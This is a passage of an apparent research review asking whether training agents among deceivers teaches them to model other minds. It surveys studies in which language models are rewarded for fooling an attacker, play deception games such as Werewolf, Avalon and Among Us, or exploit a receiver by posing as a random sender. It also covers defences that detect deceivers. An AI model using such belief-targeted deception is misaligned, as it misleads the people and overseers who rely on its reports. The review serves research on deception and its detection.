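| Do deceivers build trust before they betray it? | Repeated Avalon, if agents keep their roles from game to game |
| Can small networks learn to mislead without language? | Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task |

Secret Mafia belongs on this list only if the opponents follow the rules, and *The Traitors* only if the two sides use different models. SMAC-Talk would first have to be changed so that agents benefit from using each other's messages.

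None of these benchmarks trains a deceiver to use ordinary language against a team that depends on its reports, though the parts exist separately. Anthropic's listener depends on its scouts. Ju and colleagues' insider was trained to persuade, but the agents it misled in debates could have answered the questions alone. A researcher could combine the two by putting a similarly trained insider among the scouts and training the listener in turn.

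## Does facing deceivers make agents model other minds?

One argument for training agents among deceivers is that it might teach them more than caution. An agent that has to lie well, or catch liars, might learn to reason about what others know and want. The argument has three steps:

1. To deceive somebody, an agent must predict what they will believe.
2. To resist deception, an agent must predict what a sender wants.
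3. Training that rewards deceiving and resisting deception therefore favours agents with theory of mind.

The main alternative is that agents need only simple statistics. A receiver can count how often each sender has been right, and a deceiver can repeat whatever worked last time. For example, a listener in Anthropic's scouts experiment could do well by tracking each scout's reliability, without considering what any scout wanted.

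### Can an agent deceive without predicting beliefs?

Some studies define deception in a way that already requires theory of mind, so their experiments can't test whether misleading others requires it. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that competes with a partner for a reward in a box. One version acts directly on its preferences and heads for the box. The other considers what its partner will infer from its behaviour and gives misleading cues. The study defines deception as manipulating another agent's beliefs, so only the second version can deceive. *The Influence of Lying in a Negotiation Setting* (Brok, 2023) similarly adopts a definition on which liars want their listener to think that both of them believe the statement.

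An animal or agent can send misleading signals without modeling other minds. Brok describes Photuris fireflies, which imitate the light signals of female Photinus fireflies and eat the males that come to mate. Evolution produced the trick, so the firefly needn't think about what the males believe. Likewise, the self-interested agent in Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task learned to send false maps without needing to model its teammates' beliefs, because the training method calculated how its messages would change their moves. The agent in Rescue the General estimated what others believed, but only because the designers had built that estimate into its reward.

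A fixed trick works less well against a target who already knows something. Suppose the driver has just walked the near half of the south road and found it clear. A deceiver who reports a landslide on that stretch reveals that it is lying, so it needs to find out what the driver knows before choosing a lie.

In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) built a task around this problem. An attacker tries to find out, for instance, which team an employee named Diana works in. A defender knows the answer and has to convince the attacker of a wrong one. Both know the company's full structure of divisions, departments and teams. In about two thirds of the test cases, the attacker also knows part of the answer, such as Diana's division, but nobody tells the defender which part. An attacker that knows the division can tell that the defender is lying if the defender names a department in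 a different one.

The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter language model as the defender, using a fooling reward, a belief reward, or both. The defender receives the fooling reward when the attacker ends the conversation confident of a wrong answer and has learned nothing new that is true. It receives the belief reward when it correctly identifies what the attacker knew at the start. The fooling rates below cover only cases where the attacker had some prior knowledge.

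| Training | Attackers fooled | Attacker's knowledge correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 36.0% |
| Imitating its own successful conversations | 12.5% | 33.8% |
| Fooling reward | 34.4% | 49.0% |
| Belief reward | 40.6% | 53.3% |
| Both rewards | 42.4% | 58.7% |

A defender rewarded only for deception also got better at working out what the attacker knew, and one rewarded only for working this out tripled its success at deception. This is the most direct support for the argument, since each reward improved a skill it didn't target. But every trained defender had instructions to estimate the attacker's beliefs on each turn and use the estimate to mislead. Training improved something the defenders had already been told to do, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would start doing it by themselves.

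The two skills also moved in opposite directions when the defender met a new attacker that pretended to know more than it did. The defender trained only to fool attackers correctly identified what this one knew 34.7% of the time, down from 49.0%, but fooled it in 45.8% of cases, up from 34.4%. Its success at fooling the attacker evidently didn't depend entirely on knowing what the attacker knew.

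### Does resisting deception require predicting motives?

Facing deceivers often doesn't make agents model other minds. For example, a driver who hears from all four scouts can identify any single liar by counting contradictions among their reports. The scouts' motives matter when their reports and past records leave a tie over whom to believe.

Suppose the driver calls only A and B, whose past reports have all been true. A reports a landslide on the near half of the south road, and B reports one on the near half of the north road. There is only one landslide, so one of them is lying, but the driver can't tell which from their records. Suppose the driver also knows that the deceiver earns its reward only for a wreck on the north road. If A is the deceiver, its lie sends the driver north into the landslide, and A earns the reward. If B is the deceiver, its lie sends the driver south, where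 a wreck earns B nothing. A is therefore the likely liar, and the driver should go south.

A driver could learn to make the same choice without thinking about motives. If the deceiver's reward never changes, the driver will learn from experience to believe scouts who warn about the north road. This habit earns the same reward as reasoning about what the deceiver wants, so training will tend to produce whichever is easier to learn. The third step of the argument therefore fails in any environment where such a habit works well enough.

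### When the sender thinks further ahead than the receiver

A receiver may also face a sender whose strategy it cannot represent at all. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, simulated this case. In a cognitive hierarchy, each agent assumes that the others reason one step less deeply than it does. The simulations involve three kinds of agent:

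- A simple sender doesn't model the receiver.
- The receiver assumes that it faces a simple sender and tries to work out which type.
- A strategic sender predicts what the receiver will believe after each move.

The strategic sender uses first-order theory of mind, because it represents the receiver's beliefs. The receiver considers the sender's goals, but it can't represent a sender trying to influence its conclusions.

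The agents play the ultimatum game for 12 rounds. In each round, the sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way, and otherwise neither gets anything.

Simple senders come in three types. One makes every offer at random. The other two try to keep as much as they can, and one gains only from offers below 0.9, the other only from offers below 0.5. Both start near zero and raise their offers when the receiver refuses. Refusing low offers therefore gets the receiver better offers from these two. A random sender's next offer doesn't depend on the answer, so refusing only loses the current offer, and a receiver that thinks the sender is random accepts everything.

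The strategic sender exploits this by posing as a random one. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a greedy sender would be very unlikely to make, and then offers much less. The receiver remains convinced, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of offers:

$$P(\text{sequence} \mid \text{random sender}) = \left(\frac{1}{11}\right)^{12}.$$

A long run of low offers is still very suspicious, because a random sender would follow its opening offer with eleven offers of 0.2 or less in only about one in 1.6 million games. The receiver misses this because it picks the best fit among the types it knows without checking whether that type fits well. On average, the strategic sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how greedy the sender was.

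Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver a way to detect a sender that doesn't match any type it knows. The receiver simulates how each known type would behave and makes two checks. It compares its total earnings with the range it would expect from that type. It also runs the offers through an ordinary file-compression program, which shrinks a repetitive sequence more than a random one. If no known type passes both checks, the receiver refuses every offer for the rest of the game. This also hurts the receiver, but the strategic sender can foresee the refusal, so it makes larger and more varied offers to avoid it. The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

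The receiver didn't necessarily earn more when the gap was smaller. Some settings of the checks cut its reward by more than half, because the sender eventually preferred to trigger the refusal. Strict settings also made the receiver stop interacting with senders that really were random. The best settings depended on the kind of sender.

The receiver in these games resists deception without predicting the deceiver's plan, which counts against the second step of the argument. But a record of reliability isn't enough, because an offer of money is neither true nor false, so the receiver needs a good model of how ordinary senders behave. The simulations also don't show whether training would produce deeper reasoning, because the researchers fixed how far ahead each agent could reason.

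### Comparing words with actions

Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, have agents check a neighbour's messages against its behaviour. They use Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task and have each agent send its observations in readable form. Before relying on a neighbour's messages, the receiver works out what it would do if it had observed what the neighbour reports, and compares this with what the neighbour does.

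Let $o$ be the reported observation, $a$ the neighbour's action, and $a^*$ the action that the receiver would have chosen. Let $V$ be the receiver's own estimate of how good an action is. The action is inconsistent with the message if

$$V(o, a^*) - V(o, a) > \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a tolerance for small differences. Trust in each neighbour starts at 1. A consistent action raises it and an inconsistent one lowers it, by an amount that depends on how often the neighbour has behaved that way before. If the scouts had cars of their own, a scout who reported that the north road was blocked and then drove up it would lose the driver's trust.

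In tests with three team members and one self-interested agent, this defence covered about as much of the map as a filter trained to reject unusual messages. The team then retrained alongside the self-interested agent, which changed the team's messages. The filter stopped working, but comparing words with actions worked as well as before. This defence distrusted honest agents more often than it trusted the liar.

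Whether this counts as theory of mind depends on how strictly one defines the term. Piazza and Behzadan use it loosely, as a guide to designing defences, and say that an agent needn't model another's beliefs directly. Their receiver takes the neighbour's perspective, unlike a method that only counts past errors, but it can only do so by working out what it would do itself in the neighbour's place. It doesn't model the liar's goals, so it can't predict the next lie. It would mistake an honest agent with a different goal for a liar, and would miss a liar that acted as if its lies were true. The method is a consistency check with some perspective-taking, and falls short of reasoning about a deceiver's motives.

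### Is it more useful to lie or to think ahead?

Brok compared the two in Colored Trails, a negotiation game. Two agents hold coloured chips, and each needs certain chips to reach its goal on a board. Neither knows where the other's goal is. They take turns proposing how to divide the chips, and a good division can help both. Brok added messages in which an agent names its goal, truthfully or not.

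Higher orders of theory of mind generally helped agents more than the ability to send messages or to lie. Agents that could lie did no better than honest ones, plausibly because stating a false goal leads the other side to make offers the liar can't use. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), an earlier study of negotiation without these messages, found that reasoning about another's reasoning helps most when the situation is hard to predict.

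These results weaken the case for using deceivers as a special training tool, because ordinary bargaining already rewards an agent for working out what its partner wants, even when everyone is honest. The results don't apply directly to the two-roads problem, where the deceiver gains only if the driver fails.

Some simulations do connect deception with deeper reasoning. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* uses an evolutionary game in which agents with different levels of theory of mind deceive one another and investigate deception, and concludes that deception drives the higher levels to emerge. In *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, a buyer's actions reveal its preferences to a seller. Although the agents only tried to maximise their own reward, buyers learned to distort these signals and sellers became sceptical of them. But the researchers supplied the theory of mind in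 both cases. The first population selected among levels it was given, and the buyers and sellers found new uses for an ability they already had, so neither study shows agents acquiring theory of mind through training.

### A player who wants to look guilty

In ordinary Werewolf, a villager can succeed by voting for whoever looks most suspicious, without considering why anyone behaves as they do. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) makes this shortcut unreliable by adding a Jester, who wins only by being voted out, in which case everyone else loses. A suspicious player may now be a werewolf, whom the villagers should remove, or the Jester, whom they should leave alone.

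Each game has six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and the Jester, all played by the same model. Mittal ran ten games per model in two conditions. In one, the model wrote down lessons after each game for the next game's Jester to read.

| Model | Jester's wins without lessons | Jester's wins with lessons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 60% |

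The werewolves won only 5 of the 60 games. In a separate comparison with GPT-4.1, the villagers won 35% of games with a Jester and all 11 games in which an extra villager replaced the Jester. Mittal concludes that the model had been following suspicion instead of reasoning about what each player wanted. That is probably part of the explanation, but a Jester would make the game harder even for villagers who reasoned perfectly. Another model that read the transcripts identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, almost the same as the 25% expected from guessing among the four roles, so the villagers may have had little evidence to reason from.

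The werewolves' votes are more revealing, because a werewolf knows who its partner is and can infer that any other player who looks guilty must be harmless or the Jester. Voting for that player risks losing the game at once, and the instructions warned against it. GPT-4.1's werewolves nevertheless voted for the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of games. Two werewolves who each voted at random for anyone but their partner would do so in about a quarter of games. DeepSeek's werewolves did so in 20% to 30% of games, roughly the same as random voters, and Llama's did so in 30% to 40%, perhaps slightly worse than random. Mittal also counts werewolves killing the Jester at night as self-sabotage, but this stops the Jester from winning, so it isn't clearly a mistake.

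The lessons are weaker evidence. About 15% of DeepSeek's lessons distinguished looking like a werewolf from looking like a villager, compared with 5% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's, and DeepSeek's Jester improved most. But when Mittal reran GPT-4.1 with the players' names shuffled between roles, lessons raised its Jester's win rate from 62.5% to 93.3%. The depth of reasoning in the lessons therefore doesn't reliably predict how much they help. All three models were more than a year old by December 2026, and newer ones may vote more carefully.

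### Asking agents what others believe

A more direct approach is to have agents write down their beliefs about the other players. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, built a collection of 5,000 statements from 250 simulated games of a simplified Avalon, with three good players and two evil ones. Language models wrote most of the dialogue, using 37 tactics such as half-truths, cherry-picking and reverse accusations. In each round, one good player, the investigator, also produces a reasoning trace with several parts for every other player:

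- the best case that the player is good, and the best case that the player is evil;
- a level of suspicion, from minimal to extreme;
- what the player seems to believe;
- for strong suspects only, what the player wants the investigator to believe.

The final trace correctly listed both evil players in 93.2% of games, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing. Saad and colleagues used the traces to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The best trained version identified both evil players in 18 of 25 new games, as did Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol identified both in 16 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model identified both in 6 or 12 games, depending on the prompt.

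The improvement carried over only partly to 20 games that people had played. Every trained version did better than the untrained model when judged round by round. But the version that did best on the simulated games named exactly the right pair at the end of only 35% of the human games. The untrained model did so in 20% of them with the same prompt and 40% with a different one.

These results don't show whether reasoning about beliefs helps, because every trained version learned the nested beliefs along with everything else. Training the same model on traces without nested beliefs would test this. Most of the nested beliefs also can't be checked against the truth. A model following an assigned tactic wrote the evil players' lines, so there may be no fact about what those players believed. The rewards that compare the trace with the truth cover only who was evil. Mission results alone were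 enough to identify the evil players in only 12 games, so the detector also needed the dialogue, but it could have learned which ways of talking give evil players away without getting the nested beliefs right. During training, it could also have copied earlier verdicts, because the prompt contained correct traces from earlier rounds. Copying the latest correct verdict would have solved 18 of the 25 test games.

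Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, asked for beliefs during play. The thesis covers more than 8,700 games of Among Us with 21 models. Before and after each discussion, every player privately states how likely each of the others is to be an impostor. The deception score of impostor $i$ is the average drop in the crewmates' suspicion,

$$\Delta S_i = \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{j \in O_i}\left(b_j^{\text{before}}(i) - b_j^{\text{after}}(i)\right),$$

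where $O_i$ is the set of living crewmates and $b_j(i)$ is the probability that crewmate $j$ gives to $i$ being an impostor. If average suspicion rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the score is −0.1. A similar measure of detection compares each player's stated probabilities with the true roles.

When one model played every role, the average deception score was negative for all 21 models, meaning that discussion generally made crewmates more suspicious of the impostors. When different models played each other, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with its detection score (0.81). Its rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with its deception score (0.22) and more strongly with how well it survived and made progress (0.47). Winning is therefore a poor measure of skill at deception, as it was in the MINDGAMES competition, where opponents' rule-breaking decided many games.

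A negative score doesn't prove that the impostors lied badly, because a discussion also brings out genuine evidence, and suspicion might have risen further if they had said nothing. Mirakhor could test this by replaying meetings with the impostor silent. The simulator also gives impostors a choice of three ready-made cover stories, which leaves them less to plan. And a crewmate could get a high detection score just by comparing alibis, without knowing what anybody believes, although the thesis describes these scores as theory-of-mind metrics.

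### What would count as evidence?

An agent that models other minds should keep its advantage when learned habits stop working. The example in which A and B contradict each other can be used to test this. The designer trains a driver with a deceiver who profits from wrecks on the north road, then announces that the deceiver now profits only from wrecks on the south road, which makes B the likely liar. A driver who reasons about motives should start believing A at once, while one who has only learned to believe warnings about the north road will be wrong every time. The transfer tests so far are less demanding. Xiao and colleagues changed the attacker's instructions but kept the task, and Saad and colleagues moved from simulated players to people but stayed with Avalon.

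The agent should also be able to report others' false beliefs. After sending the driver the wrong way, A should report that the driver thinks the south road is blocked, even though A knows it is clear. Xiao and colleagues measured something close to this by comparing the defender's estimate with the attacker's stated beliefs on every turn. Training the defender only to fool the attacker raised its accuracy from 49.3% to 62.4%. Such reports are convincing only if the agent acts on them, so a designer should change what the other party knows and check that the agent's choice changes too.

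Finally, removing information about beliefs or motives should make the agent worse only where that information matters. A driver who relied on motives but no longer knows what the deceiver gains from should fall to 50% when A and B disagree, but do as well as before when all four scouts report. Removing too much at once makes the result ambiguous. *Readable Minds* (2026) found that language models playing poker modelled their opponents, and based deception on what they had inferred, only when they had a memory of earlier play. But that memory also holds statistics on past behaviour, so losing it would hurt both a player that models other minds and one that relies only on those statistics, as in the rival explanation.

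Even an agent that passed all these tests might have had the ability before it met a deceiver. To show that deceivers produced it, researchers would have to train copies of one agent for equally long, some with deceivers, others with honest partners who make mistakes, and others with negotiators who have their own goals, then test all the copies on an unfamiliar game that requires reasoning about beliefs. Brok's results are a reason to include the negotiators, who might teach as much theory of mind as the deceivers do.
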